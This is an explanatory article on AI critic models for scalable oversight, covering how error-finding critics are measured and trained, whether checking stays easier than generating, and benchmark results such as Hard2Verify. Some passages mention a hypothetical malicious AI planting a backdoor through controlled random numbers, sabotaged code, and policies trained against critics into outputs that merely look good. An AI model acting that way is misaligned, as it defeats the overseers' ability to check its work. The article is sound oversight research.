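# Whether AI critics that locate errors keep up as the models they review improve

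## What a critic does and how its performance is measured

An AI critic is a language model that reads another model's output and points out where that output is wrong. The output may be a proof, a computer program, a summary or an answer to a question. Researchers call the model under review the policy or, in many papers, the generator. The critic's comments go to an overseer, which is either a person who rates the output or an automatic training process that rewards or penalizes the policy for it.

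Developers build critics because models' answers have become hard for people to check. They train chat assistants with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. This works only as far as people can tell good answers from bad ones. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), which announced a critic named CriticGPT, explained that as ChatGPT becomes more accurate, its mistakes become more subtle and raters have more trouble spotting them. The search for ways around this limit is called scalable oversight, and critics are one of the simpler proposals. They rely on the fact that confirming a reported bug takes less work than finding it, as Saunders, Yeh and colleagues explained in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022).

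Improvement in the policy creates the need for critics, but it also makes their work harder because the policy's errors become rarer and harder to see. A critic can therefore get better every year and still fall behind. Whether critics do fall behind depends a good deal on what one measures.

(Reinforcement learning has an older use of the word. There a critic is a model that estimates how much reward the policy can expect from a given point onward, as *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) defines it. That kind of critic outputs a number and finds no errors.)

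### A verdict and a localized critique

Suppose that a policy has to find every real number x for which x² − 4 = 3x − 6, and writes this:

1. The left side factors as (x − 2)(x + 2).
2. The right side factors as 3(x − 2).
3. Dividing both sides by x − 2 gives x + 2 = 3.
4. So x = 1 is the only solution.

A critic can return as little as a one-word verdict, "wrong". That verdict is correct here, and an overseer can use it to reject the answer, but anyone who wants to know why the answer is wrong must check all four steps or trust the critic. A critique is easier to check mainly when it is localized, meaning that it names the step, line or passage where the error lies. A localized critique of this answer would read: "Step 3 divides by x − 2, a quantity that may be zero; x = 2 also solves the equation." A reader can confirm this in a few seconds by substituting 2 into the equation.

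Critiques of real outputs look much the same. CriticGPT, described in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024), attaches each comment to a passage it quotes from the answer. In the paper's example, a program should open files only inside one safe folder, but it checks only whether the file's path begins with the folder's name. The critic quotes that line and explains that a user can get around the check with a symbolic link or a folder with a similar name. For mathematics, *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang et al., 2024) contains 3,400 model-written solutions in which experts marked the earliest wrong step, if there was one. One solution, which involves cos 568°, is correct for two steps, then uses the identity cos θ = cos(180° − θ), which is missing a minus sign. The critic's task is to return the number of that step.

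ProcessBench asks only for the first error because it is debatable whether later steps count as wrong. Step 4 above correctly derives x = 1 from x + 2 = 3, but it relies on the error in step 3. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of solutions to olympiad problems, follows the strict standard of competition graders and counts every step that builds on a mistake as wrong. Under this rule, the example has two wrong steps, and a critic that flags only step 3 catches half of them. Step-level catch rates from benchmarks with different rules are therefore not directly comparable.

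A mistake can be spread over many parts of an answer. OpenAI's work on CriticGPT covered only errors that a reviewer can point to in one place, and OpenAI listed this as a limitation.

### Catch rate, false-alarm rate, flag precision and localization accuracy

For example, a critic might review 100 solutions, 40 flawed and 60 sound, and flag 30 of the flawed ones and 6 of the sound ones.

The catch rate is the share of flawed outputs that the critic marks as flawed, here 30 out of 40, or 75%. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound outputs that it marks as flawed, here 6 out of 60, or 10%. Both rates can apply to whole outputs, as in this example, or to single steps. Neither figure means much without the other, since any critic can raise its catch rate by flagging more.

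Localization accuracy is the share of flawed outputs in which the critic names the true error, which in most mathematical benchmarks means the earliest wrong step. If our critic does so in 20 of the 40 flawed solutions, its localization accuracy is 50%. It rejected the other ten solutions it flagged for the wrong reason. *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout* (2026) explains that a verdict is a choice between two options, so a guess is right half the time, and that a critique can make a mistake partway through and still reach the correct verdict. An overseer who checks the step named in such a critique will find nothing wrong with it and may then approve the flawed solution.

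Flag precision is the share of the critic's flags that point to real errors. If a flag counts as right whenever the solution is flawed, precision here is 30 out of 36, or 83%. If the flag must also land on the actual error, it is 20 out of 36, or 56%. This is the rate a busy rater sees when checking flags. Unlike the other three measures, it depends on how common errors are. If the catch rate and false-alarm rate stay the same, flag precision falls as flawed outputs become rarer.

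These definitions require an answer key. McAleese and colleagues had no key that covered every possible bug in open-ended code, so they asked contractors to score critiques from 1 to 7 on whether they caught a particular bug known beforehand, whether they left out any clear and severe problem, whether they contained invented bugs or nitpicks, and how helpful they were overall. Scores for the known bug correspond roughly to the catch rate, and scores for invented bugs to flag precision.

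### A warning about "positive", and the balanced F1 score

Many papers on AI verifiers call a correct answer positive, the reverse of medical testing, where a positive result means the disease was found. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) defines the true positive rate (TPR) as the probability that the verifier accepts a correct response, and the true negative rate (TNR) as the probability that it rejects an incorrect one. Its TNR is therefore the catch rate, and one minus its TPR is the false-alarm rate. Similarly, *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) uses "high false-positive rates" to describe models that pass flawed proofs, so its false positives are missed errors, not false alarms. OpenAI's account of CriticGPT, which discusses a trade-off between precision and recall, follows the medical convention and treats a bug as the positive.

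To get one number out of two rates, Pandit and colleagues use what they call the balanced F1 score. With C for the catch rate and F for the false-alarm rate, it is the harmonic mean of C and 1 − F:

$$\text{balanced F1} = \frac{2\,C\,(1-F)}{C + (1-F)}$$

A harmonic mean leans towards the smaller of its two inputs, and if either is zero the result is zero. That property earns the score its place. A critic that approves everything never raises a false alarm, so 1 − F equals 1, but it also catches nothing, so C equals 0 and the numerator vanishes. Other summaries flatter it. Here are the critic from the example and two useless ones on the same 100 solutions:

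| Critic | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Share of verdicts right | Plain mean of C and 1 − F | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The critic in the example | 75% | 10% | 84% | 82.5% | 82% |
| Approves everything | 0% | 0% | 60% | 50% | 0% |
| Rejects everything | 100% | 100% | 40% | 50% | 0% |

ProcessBench calls its balanced score "F1", which in most of machine learning means a different quantity, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. The inputs to the balanced score also change with the task. *Attention-Graph Curvature for the Verification of Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) gives the exact inputs for ProcessBench's version: the fraction of correct solutions in which the critic flags no step, and the fraction of erroneous solutions whose first flagged step is the one that the experts marked. The second input is localization accuracy, which replaces the catch rate. Our critic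 scores 82% on verdicts but only 64% by this measure.

Random guessing also produces different scores. A critic that tosses a coin for each verdict gets a balanced F1 of about 50%. On a six-step solution, a critic that picks at random among the six steps and "no error" would be right about one time in seven, or about 14%.

### How developers make critics

The easiest critic to build is a general-purpose language model with a suitable prompt. Zheng and colleagues show the model a problem and a solution cut into numbered paragraphs, and ask for the number of the earliest paragraph that contains an error, or −1 if there is none. The model writes out its reasoning before it gives the number, so the overseer gets an explanation along with the location. Pandit and colleagues instead ask for a yes or no on every step, and take the first "no" as the first error. A prompted critic needs no labelled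 data, and a developer can replace it as soon as a better general model appears. However, the developer does not set its strictness directly, because that depends on the model and the wording of the prompt.

A developer can also train a model to write critiques. Saunders and colleagues trained a model to imitate critiques that people had written of model-written summaries. McAleese and colleagues used RLHF, mostly on code with planted bugs. Contractors edited ChatGPT's code to insert a subtle bug, described the bug as if they had just caught it in code review, and then ranked several critiques of the altered code. A reward model learned to predict the rankings, and reinforcement learning trained CriticGPT to score well on it. Unlike an unaltered answer, code with a planted bug gives the contractor something definite to look for. The drawback is that people made up most of the errors in the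 training data.

Reinforcement learning also requires a choice of what to reward, and methods differ. In *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the critic writes an analysis of a program, suggestions and a verdict. The policy then revises the program, and the critic is rewarded if the revision passes the tests. Shao and colleagues had no tests to run, because their policy writes proofs in ordinary mathematical language. Their verifier lists the problems in a proof and grades it 0, 0.5 or 1, and the reward shrinks as the grade gets further from an expert's. With this reward alone, the verifier could get full reward on a flawed proof by giving the right grade and inventing problems. They therefore trained a second model, a meta-verifier, to judge whether the listed problems exist and justify the grade, and multiplied the reward by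 its score. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has its critic label every step but rewards only the final verdict, on the theory that the step labels will improve as the verdicts do.

A process reward model, in its basic form, scores each step of a solution but gives no written explanation, so the overseer learns where to look but not what is wrong. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had people mark the steps of model-written solutions as positive, negative or neutral, and trained a model on the marks up to the first wrong step. The model estimates the probability that each step is correct, and the product of these probabilities is the solution's score. For the equation above, step scores of 0.98, 0.97, 0.20 and 0.60 would give a product of about 0.11, and a threshold of 0.5 would flag step 3. Raising the threshold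 catches more errors but also causes more false alarms.

Human step labels are expensive, so many process reward models learn from automatic ones. A common method estimates how often attempts that continue from a given step reach the right final answer. Pandit and colleagues object that this measures whether a step *could* lead to a correct answer, not whether the step is correct. Process reward models and written critics also now overlap. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a generative kind that writes a critique of a step before scoring it, and *ScalePRM* (2025) trains models both with and without a written rationale before each step's verdict.

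### Three questions inside "keeping pace"

People who ask whether critics keep pace may have quite different situations in mind.

In one case, a developer trains a critic and keeps using it unchanged while the policy improves. The question is whether this fixed critic's catch rate holds. An outside auditor who has only older models faces the same question.

Most developers would rather update the critic along with the policy. A matched critic comes from the same model as the policy or from one of equal strength. It is stronger than the old fixed critic, but it must also find the errors of a model as good as itself, so the question is whether its catch rate holds as both improve. Saunders and colleagues trained a single model as both policy and critic, so that the critic would have every ability the policy had. Shao and colleagues retrain their verifier in rounds, using new proofs whose problems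 the previous verifier could miss on a single attempt.

The remaining question is whether the critic's help to the overseer declines as the reviewed models improve. Help is the difference between the overseer's performance with the critic and without it, so it depends on both the critic and the overseer. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) applies this idea to training a critic whose critiques the policy itself uses to revise its work. A critique receives credit only if it identifies a real weakness, the policy follows it, and the revision improves on that point.

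Different measures can lead to different conclusions about whether a critic keeps up. If a policy improves and a fixed critic's catch rate drops from 80% to 60%, the critic has fallen behind by the fixed-critic standard, but a new critic built from the new policy might still catch 80%. The old critic might even be helping raters more than before. If raters on their own used to find 60% of the flaws and now find 20%, while raters with the critic went from 85% to 60%, the critic's contribution has grown from 25 percentage points to 40. A catch rate can also hold steady while the critic helps less. This can happen when flawed outputs become so rare that most flags are false alarms and raters stop reading them. It can also happen when the critic correctly judges an answer to be bad but can't identify what is wrong with it, which researchers call the discriminator-critique gap.

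## Three views on whether critics keep up

Some researchers expect critics to keep pace with the models they review, while others have given reasons to expect the opposite. A middle view is that the outcome depends on how a developer trains and uses the critic. Each view rests on a short chain of reasoning, and most of the steps can be checked for soundness before looking at any measurements.

### Why critics might keep up

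The central claim is that checking work is easier than producing it. Saunders and colleagues make the narrower claim that recognizing an error is easier than avoiding it. The writer of a twenty-step proof has to get every step right, but a reader can reject the proof after finding one bad step. A model could therefore fail to solve a problem and still identify what is wrong with its attempt.

They compare this with P and NP, two classes of yes-or-no problems in the theory of computation. P contains the problems that a computer can solve in reasonable time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP contains the problems for which every "yes" answer has a certificate, a short piece of evidence that a computer can check in reasonable time. Finding two numbers that multiply to 8,051 takes trial and error, but checking 83 and 97 takes one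 multiplication. Every problem in P is also in NP. Most computer scientists believe that NP also contains problems outside P, whose solutions are easy to check but hard to find, though nobody has proved it.

Leike's *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) extends the claim well beyond formal problems. Its examples include spectators who can tell who is winning a match they could never play in, and shoppers comparing phones they couldn't build. Reviewers also spend only hours on a paper that took months to write, yet separate committees tend to agree on whether to accept it. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, since two committees can overlook the same flaw. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* adds sudoku puzzles and large websites. A team takes years to write such a site, but a visitor can quickly see that it works.

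Confirming an error that someone else has located is easier still, which matters because the overseer is often a person. McAleese and colleagues expect language models and critics to keep improving, but add: "Human intelligence will not." If critics search for errors and people only confirm what they find, the harder task goes to the critics, which are improving.

Finally, a developer can build the critic from the same base model as the policy, as Saunders and colleagues did, so that every improvement in the base model improves both. A critic that is as capable as the policy and has the easier task should stay ahead at every level of capability.

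The people who make this case have doubts about it. Saunders and colleagues saw larger models get better at critiquing themselves, but wrote that they had no strong reason to think the trend was fundamental. They also did not know whether it would hold if a developer trained both policy and critic with reinforcement learning. That doubt matters more now because developers rely heavily on reinforcement learning, and what a policy learns in that stage reaches the critic only if the developer builds the critic from the trained policy or gives it comparable training. McAleese and colleagues point out that the bugs people plant differ from the ones models make, and that a critic may remove some human biases from the ratings while adding biases of its own. Leike is an author of both OpenAI papers, so these are not three independent opinions.

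### What the comparison with P and NP supports

The comparison supports the overseer's half of the work much better than the critic's. When an answer is wrong, the located error is the certificate, as the missing solution x = 2 was for the equation x² − 4 = 3x − 6. The overseer only has to check the certificate, but the critic has to find it, which complexity theorists believe is the hard part.

Saunders and colleagues give a more formal version of the analogy, with the same gap. They treat the human as a computer with limited time and the model as a computer with unlimited power, and ask which problems the two can solve together. People who can only demonstrate a task can train models to solve problems in P. People who can judge proposed solutions can train them to solve problems in NP. With a critic's help, they can go one level higher, to questions of the form "is there an answer to which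 nobody can raise an objection that a human would recognize as valid?" The scheme assumes that the critic, having unlimited power, finds a valid objection whenever one exists, so it can't settle the dispute over whether real critics do.

Some answers come with a certificate, which is information that proves them correct. A number's factors are one example, because multiplying them confirms the answer. Zhou and colleagues also mention convex optimization, where a solver can supply a second set of numbers (a dual certificate) that proves no better solution exists. For tasks like these, the critic only has to run a routine check, so it will keep up with a model of any strength. But much of what people want critics to review has no such certificate.

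When a proof in ordinary mathematical prose skips a step with "it follows that", the critic has to fill the gap or find a counterexample to decide whether there is an error, and either can be as hard as the original problem. Zhou and colleagues noticed that verifiers often solve the problem themselves and compare the results. A verifier that does this benefits little from checking being easier than solving, and it may reject a correct solution when its own is wrong.

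Long programs are hard to check for a different reason. An input that makes a program fail is a short proof that it has a bug, but there is usually no equally short proof that it has none. Wei's visitor can see that a website works without knowing whether it leaks passwords. Leike raises the harder case of code that may contain sabotage, which nobody should run before reviewing it. Rewriting such code might be easier than finding a hidden flaw in it. He cites Rice's theorem, under which no general procedure can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property. Programmers can keep to constructions they understand, but reviewers have to judge whatever they receive. Their only alternative is to send back code that is too tangled to judge, which works only if the policy can write a version they can check.

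Forecasts and policy advice may be the worst case for critics, because the evidence becomes available only when the predicted events happen. Saunders and colleagues give the example of asking how to solve climate change. Evaluating the answer raises complex economic questions, which in turn require predictions about the effects of climate change.

Some tasks are inherently harder to check than to do. Leike gives two examples. Writing your own signature is easier than judging whether a scribble is yours, and encrypting a picture of a dog is easier than telling whether some data is an encrypted picture of a dog. When he repeated the signature example in a talk, an audience member replied that digital signatures work the other way round, since they are very hard to produce without the secret key and anyone can verify them. Leike accepted this in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* and said that what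 matters is whether checking is easier for the tasks we care about. He thinks it is for academic research. *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* (Gutiérrez, 2026) also denies that verification is universally easier. Some false claims break a rule of syntax or arithmetic, but others take much the same expertise to detect as the right answer takes to produce.

### Why critics might fall behind

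The argument on the other side comes in pieces, and several of them are from people who are hopeful about critics.

One piece is about which errors disappear first. As a policy improves, it stops making the obvious mistakes sooner than the obscure ones, so the errors that remain are the harder ones to detect. A critic can then lose ground without getting any worse. Suppose that a policy's errors are of three kinds, that a fixed critic catches a constant share of each, and that we count the errors in 1,000 answers before and after the policy improves (the figures are invented):

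| Kind of error | Critic's catch rate | Errors by old policy | Caught | Errors by new policy | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slip in arithmetic | 90% | 60 | 54 | 10 | 9 |
| Overlooked case | 50% | 30 | 15 | 20 | 10 |
| False belief about the subject | 10% | 10 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| All errors | | 100 | 70 | 40 | 20 |

The catch rate drops from 70% to 50%, although the critic is as good at each kind of error as it was before. But the number of errors it misses also drops, from 30 to 20, so a falling catch rate does not by itself mean that more errors get past the overseer. The overseer does learn about a smaller share of the errors from the critic, which becomes serious if developers respond to the better policy by giving it harder or riskier work.

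This argument holds only if the errors that the policy stops making first are also the ones that the critic finds easiest. That is plausible, because training removes the errors that raters and tests catch, and a critic is likely to catch many of the same ones. But some errors are hard to avoid and easy to detect, such as a program that crashes on its first run, and a critic will keep catching those if the policy keeps making them. Zhou and colleagues report a pattern closer to the pessimistic one. The weaker models they studied more often made surface errors, such as contradicting themselves. The stronger ones tended to make an early mistake, such as leaving out a case, and then reason consistently from it, so the wrong solution read well throughout. The study used another language model to identify the surface errors, so this finding depends partly on how that model classified them.

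Saunders and colleagues raise the objection to their own project that if a model understood the flaws in its output, perhaps it could have avoided them. This applies to the matched critic, which has the policy's abilities and presumably also its gaps. It also applies to critics from other developers, since different models learn from much the same text. Gutiérrez notes that critics cannot be expected to reduce errors without limit when they share training data, lack the same evidence or reason in the same faulty way. Adding more such critics mostly repeats the same review.

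Training can also make a critic less effective. Suppose that half of a policy's errors are of a kind that the critic catches 90% of the time, and half are of a kind that it catches 10% of the time. The developer discards every flagged answer and trains the policy on the rest. Among the remaining errors, the hard-to-catch kind outnumbers the other by nine to one. If the policy reproduces that mixture, the same critic's catch rate falls from 50% to 18%. This can happen without anyone intending it or the policy trying to deceive. Saunders and colleagues describe the same danger for a policy that can produce some good answers but can't always explain why a worse one is worse. Training against its critiques could then lead to outputs that look good to people but aren't. They recommend improving critique ability until it at least matches the ability to produce answers, though this is hard to do.

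Leike concedes that outputs designed to mislead may be much harder to evaluate than honest ones. He gives the hypothetical example of training code in which a malicious AI system controls the source of random numbers and uses it to plant a backdoor in the model being trained. A reviewer who did not know such an attack was possible would miss it even when reading the code.

### What a second reading adds

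The objection that a model could have avoided any flaw it understood is too strong, because a model can make mistakes even on steps it knows how to do. If a model gets each step right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it completes a twenty-step solution without error with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. Nearly two thirds of its solutions therefore contain a mistake. A critic built from the same model can redo the steps one at a time, and since each new attempt succeeds 95% of the time, it should expose most of the mistakes.

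The critic's review uses fresh computation. The critic can spend as long on one suspicious line as the policy spent on the whole answer, and it can see the finished answer, whereas the policy had to commit to the opening before writing the end. Saunders and colleagues add that putting a criticism into words may help a model work out whether an answer is bad, and that a critic can search through many possible criticisms before settling on one.

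However, this helps only with slips. If an error comes from something false the model has learned about the subject, the new attempt will probably go wrong in the same place. So the objection still applies to errors of this kind, which were also the ones the better policy still made in the table above.

The policy can use extra computation too. Saunders and colleagues observe that a policy can produce several answers and keep the one its own checker scores highest, which closes some or all of the gap between how well it checks answers and how well it produces them. Reasoning models do something similar by writing a long draft and often re-examining it before answering. Their remaining errors have already gone unnoticed once. To find them, a critic from the same model needs more computation than the policy used, or information the policy lacked, such as the result of running the code. Gutiérrez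 makes the related point that models correcting themselves without outside feedback can fail, or even make their answers worse.

### Why it might depend on the arrangement

If a policy's errors change as it improves, a fixed critic will become outdated, but one that keeps learning from current errors may not. McAleese and colleagues did a little of this updating when they collected their training data. The contractors who planted bugs had access to a critic and were supposed to check that it missed each new bug in at least one of three attempts. The team replaced this critic twice during data collection, so some of the training bugs were hard for ChatGPT and others were hard for an early version of CriticGPT.

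Renewing the critic is difficult because someone has to know about the errors it currently misses. Contractors can plant only the bugs they can think of. When the policy knows more than the people who supply the training data, it might seem that nobody can teach the critic anything new.

Saunders and colleagues offer a partial answer, using the hypothetical case of a common security vulnerability that no human has discovered. A model trained on people's judgements of whether code is secure would never learn to avoid this vulnerability, because the judgements are wrong. But a model trained to predict which criticisms people would *confirm* might still identify it, since an expert could recognize the problem once it was pointed out. On this account, the people who renew a critic need to be able to confirm errors but do not have to find them first. Saunders and colleagues acknowledge that a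 model may be unable to explain some vulnerabilities to people at all, and renewal would not help in those cases.

People who hold the middle position also require less of critics. Saunders and colleagues note that a critic can help people even if some of its criticisms are invalid, as long as those don't waste too much time. Leike wants AI systems that help with alignment research, and argues that a model used for this need not point out every flaw it knows about if people have another way to find the rest. He expects assisted evaluation to work long enough to supervise a good deal of that research, but not to keep working as models become ever more capable. Others would accept weak critics that only push the policy's training in the right direction.

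Gutiérrez turns "it depends" into a formula. Let α be the share of the policy's claims that are invalid, and c the share of those errors that fall in a blind spot common to all the critics in use. For an error outside the blind spot, let δ be the probability that at least one critic flags it, and ρ the probability that someone then corrects or rejects the flagged claim. After one round of review, the share of invalid claims is

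$$\alpha_{\text{out}} = \alpha\,\bigl[\,c + (1-c)(1-\rho\,\delta)\,\bigr]$$

The first term in the brackets is the errors that no critic can detect. The second is the errors that a critic could have detected but missed, plus those it flagged but that weren't fixed. With α = 10%, c = 20%, δ = 75% and ρ = 80%, these imperfect critics cut the error rate from 10% to 5.2%. Adding more critics of the same family raises δ, but even with perfect detection and repair the error rate can't fall below αc, or 2%. Going lower requires shrinking the blind spot with new evidence, tools, independently trained models or human experts.

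In these terms, a fixed critic gets worse because δ falls and c rises as the policy changes, and a developer who renews the critic is trying to hold both steady. The formula holds only if repairs introduce no new errors, which is an optimistic assumption for real policies. It also gives every error the same weight. Halving the error rate is a large gain when the errors are typing mistakes, but it is much less reassuring if the remaining errors include a backdoor like the one in Leike's example. People who accept the same facts probably disagree in good part because some worry about this more than others.

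### The points of fact in dispute

Apart from that difference in what people fear, the positions part on five points that experiments can address:

1. **How much does a critic's catch rate fall when it reviews outputs from a stronger model?** If the easy errors do disappear first, it should fall steadily. Those who expect critics to keep up can accept a decline for a fixed critic, but they need a matched critic to hold its ground.

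2. **As models improve, does their ability to critique grow as fast as their ability to produce answers?** Passing the base model's gains to the critic is not enough if the policy gains more from them. The ability also has to include naming the flaw, not only sensing it.

3. **Do critics that learned from weaker models' mistakes find the mistakes of stronger ones?** If they do, a developer can train a critic on errors that people understand and use it on errors that they do not. If they don't, everything depends on renewal, and on whether people can still confirm the new errors.

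4. **How often do the critic and the policy share a blind spot?** This sets the floor under what any number of similar critics can achieve. It also decides whether a critic from another developer, or one with access to tools, is worth the extra trouble.

5. **When errors become rare, do enough of the critic's flags still point to real ones?** If they don't, a steady catch rate is of little use to the overseer.

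## How critics fare when the outputs come from stronger models

The most direct way to test whether a critic does worse as models improve is to keep the critic the same and change the model it reviews. Zhou and colleagues did this on a large scale in September 2025. They had fifteen language models answer the same problems, then had each model judge the answers from all fifteen, including its own. Fourteen were open models from Alibaba, Google, Meta and Mistral with between 2 and 72 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and the fifteenth was OpenAI's GPT-4o. The set contained 2,347 mathematics problems, from school exercises to olympiad questions, 1,196 college-level knowledge questions, and 901 questions that test reasoning in ordinary language.

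### One critic, fifteen policies

Strong models make mistakes mostly on hard problems, while weak models also make them on easy ones, so a critic might catch fewer of a strong model's errors only because the problems are harder. To control for difficulty, Zhou and colleagues collected 64 answers from each model to each problem and measured the catch rate only on problems where every model had given at least one wrong answer. They drew one wrong answer per problem from each model, so that every model contributed equally, and averaged the results over eight draws.

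The catch rate still fell steeply. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, acting as the critic, caught 68% of wrong mathematics answers by Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and 17% of those by Qwen3-32B, a newer and stronger Alibaba model. The rate fell for nearly all the critics in all three subject areas. In mathematics, it also fell with a 235-billion-parameter model and with two other prompts, one of which told the critic to solve the problem first.

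As the policies got stronger, critics also accepted more of the right answers. Most critics accepted over 70% of them from any policy, and nearly all of them from the strongest. Qwen2.5-72B, at least, probably got worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, rather than only becoming more lenient. Even if its acceptance of right answers had climbed from 70% to 100%, the mean of its rates on right and wrong answers would have dropped from 69% to 58.5%, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

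In one of the paper's examples, a critic misses an error it is able to find. The problem asks how likely two people are to get an even sum if each picks one of the first six primes at random. The sum is even if both pick 2 or both pick an odd prime, so the answer is 1/36 + 25/36 = 13/18. Llama-3.1-8B listed the cases correctly, but then added up all of them, including those with an odd sum, and gave a probability of 1. Qwen2.5-72B caught the contradiction and worked out the right answer. GPT-4o overlooked at the start that both people can pick 2, calculated correctly from there and arrived at 25/36. Qwen2.5-72B called this solution logically sound and approved it, although it had solved the same problem while reviewing the other answer. This suggests that the disappearance of easy errors doesn't fully explain how critics fare with stronger models, and that whether a critic catches an error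 may also depend on how well the rest of the answer reads.

The decline in surface errors among stronger policies fits this explanation. For that analysis, another OpenAI model, GPT-4.1-mini, searched 98,782 wrong answers for self-contradictions, mistakes in basic arithmetic or facts, and missing final results. But an answer with no final result is about the easiest kind to reject, so some of the critics' success with weak policies may have required little understanding of the reasoning. The analysis also doesn't compare catch rates for answers with and without surface errors, so the decline in these errors may explain only part of the decline in catch rates.

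The drop from 68% to 17% has another possible cause, because the stronger policy comes from the same developer as the critic and the weaker one does not. A critic may be more likely to accept errors like its own, as *Verification Mirage* (2026) found when models judged their own wrong answers to medical image questions. The results with GPT-4o as critic help separate the two causes, since it is the only OpenAI model among the fifteen. In all three areas, its catch rate on fairly easy problems also fell sharply as the policies became stronger. A shared developer can hardly explain that, though this comparison matched problems only by their average difficulty, not by whether every policy had erred on them. The critic in the primes example also came from a different developer than either policy. The policy's strength itself therefore seems to matter, but we can't tell how much of the 51-point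 drop it explains.

Zhou and colleagues judged answers only by their final results. A critic that rejected a wrong answer for a bad reason got full credit, so the study doesn't test whether critics can locate errors. When a critic objected to faulty reasoning that had reached the right result, the study scored the objection as a false alarm. The models date from 2024 and 2025 and are well behind today's. The study is good evidence that the effect exists, but the size of the drop may be different for current models.

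### What a better critic adds

If critics catch less as policies improve, a stronger critic may help, but Zhou and colleagues found that the benefit depends on how hard the problem is. They measured difficulty by the share of all the models' attempts that succeeded, and scored critics by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of wrong answers caught and the share of right answers accepted. On mathematics problems of medium difficulty, balanced accuracy rose almost linearly with the critic's own success at solving them. On hard problems, where 10% to 30% of attempts succeeded, it levelled off near 0.65. In part of that range, Qwen3-32B solved about 60% of the problems and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, yet they judged answers almost equally well.

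The team's explanation is that even the best of these models could not reliably solve such problems, which matters because critics often compare an answer with their own solution. In 39.1% of its false alarms on hard problems, GPT-4o made a mistake in its own solving. If that is the cause, critics that can solve these problems may not hit the same plateau. But being able to solve a problem isn't enough to judge answers to it well. On the easiest problems, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly everything, yet their balanced accuracy differed by about 0.1.

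Developers often use a critic as a filter, by sampling many answers and keeping the ones it accepts. If a share p of the answers is right, C is the critic's catch rate and F its false-alarm rate, the share of right answers among those it keeps is

$$p' = \frac{p\,(1-F)}{p\,(1-F) + (1-p)(1-C)}$$

Suppose half the answers are right. If a critic has a catch rate of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, 75% of the answers it doesn't flag are right. If the catch rate falls to 30% and the false-alarm rate to 5%, only about 58% of the unflagged answers are right.

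Filtering helped weak and middling policies most in the experiments. With GPT-4o as the critic, it reduced the gap between Google's Gemma2-9B and the larger Gemma2-27B from 10.3 percentage points to 2.5 on 181 fairly easy mathematics problems. Strong policies gained little, partly because they had fewer wrong answers to remove. Qwen3-4B already gave the right answer 93.8% of the time on these problems, so a perfect filter could have added at most 6.2 points, and filtering with GPT-4o added 1.6.

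A separate comparison grouped problems by how often the reviewed policy itself solved them, so that strong and weak policies had similar shares of wrong answers to remove. Filtering a strong policy's answers still never gained more than about 10 points. Using GPT-4o rather than Qwen2.5-7B as the critic also made little difference. On the language-reasoning problems, both caught fewer than half of the strong policy's errors, and Qwen2.5-7B, the smaller critic, caught more than GPT-4o did. This is the study's most discouraging result for developers who hope to keep up by using a bigger critic, though both critics are now old.

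### Proofs written by frontier models

Hard2Verify, a benchmark that Pandit and colleagues published in October 2025, covers much of what the larger study left out, with stronger models and a label for each step. GPT-5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 each attempted 80 recent olympiad-level problems without tools. The team kept 200 solutions with 1,860 steps, and 52 mathematical experts spent over 500 hours in total labelling every step. Each solution went through one round of annotation and three of review. The experts marked 1,080 steps as right and 780 as wrong. Only 42 of the 200 solutions were right throughout by the benchmark's strict standard, a count calculated from the published rates.

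The team tested 29 critics, including process reward models. These are the results for seven of them (the last two columns are balanced F1 scores):

| Critic | Catch rate, steps | False-alarm rate, steps | Judging whole solutions | Naming the first error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 78.7% | 5.7% | 89.5 | 69.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.6% | 11.9% | 85.5 | 52.5 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 61.7% | 5.5% | 83.7 | 60.6 |
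| Claude Sonnet 4 | 43.7% | 2.5% | 73.4 | 39.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 22.1% | 10.5% | 64.9 | 37.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.1% | 1.8% | 33.6 | 21.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 10.1% | 1.6% | 28.2 | 2.5 |

Weak critics do badly because they approve almost everything. Llama-3.3-70B accepted 98% of the right steps and 90% of the wrong ones. The team also looked at cases where ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B, a fairly good open critic, disagreed with the experts. In one, it accepted a step where Gemini 2.5 Pro claimed that an equation holds in general but proved it only at a single point. In another, it accepted a step where Claude Sonnet 4 left out a branch of a case analysis. The prime-number solution that Qwen2.5-72B approved had the same kind of gap.

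Stronger critics did much better. The best caught nearly four fifths of the wrong steps in solutions by the leading models of the time, compared with 17% in the earlier study. The tasks differed, so this comparison doesn't show that critics have caught up, but it does show that a low catch rate on a strong policy's errors is not inevitable.

The catch rates for each policy give some support to the idea that stronger policies make errors that are harder to catch. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 served as both policies and critics, and all three caught errors most easily in Claude Sonnet 4's solutions. Claude Sonnet 4 was the weakest policy, with only 4 of its 72 solutions entirely right. But GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the most trouble catching Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors, even though GPT-5 was the strongest policy and wrote the most flawless solutions.

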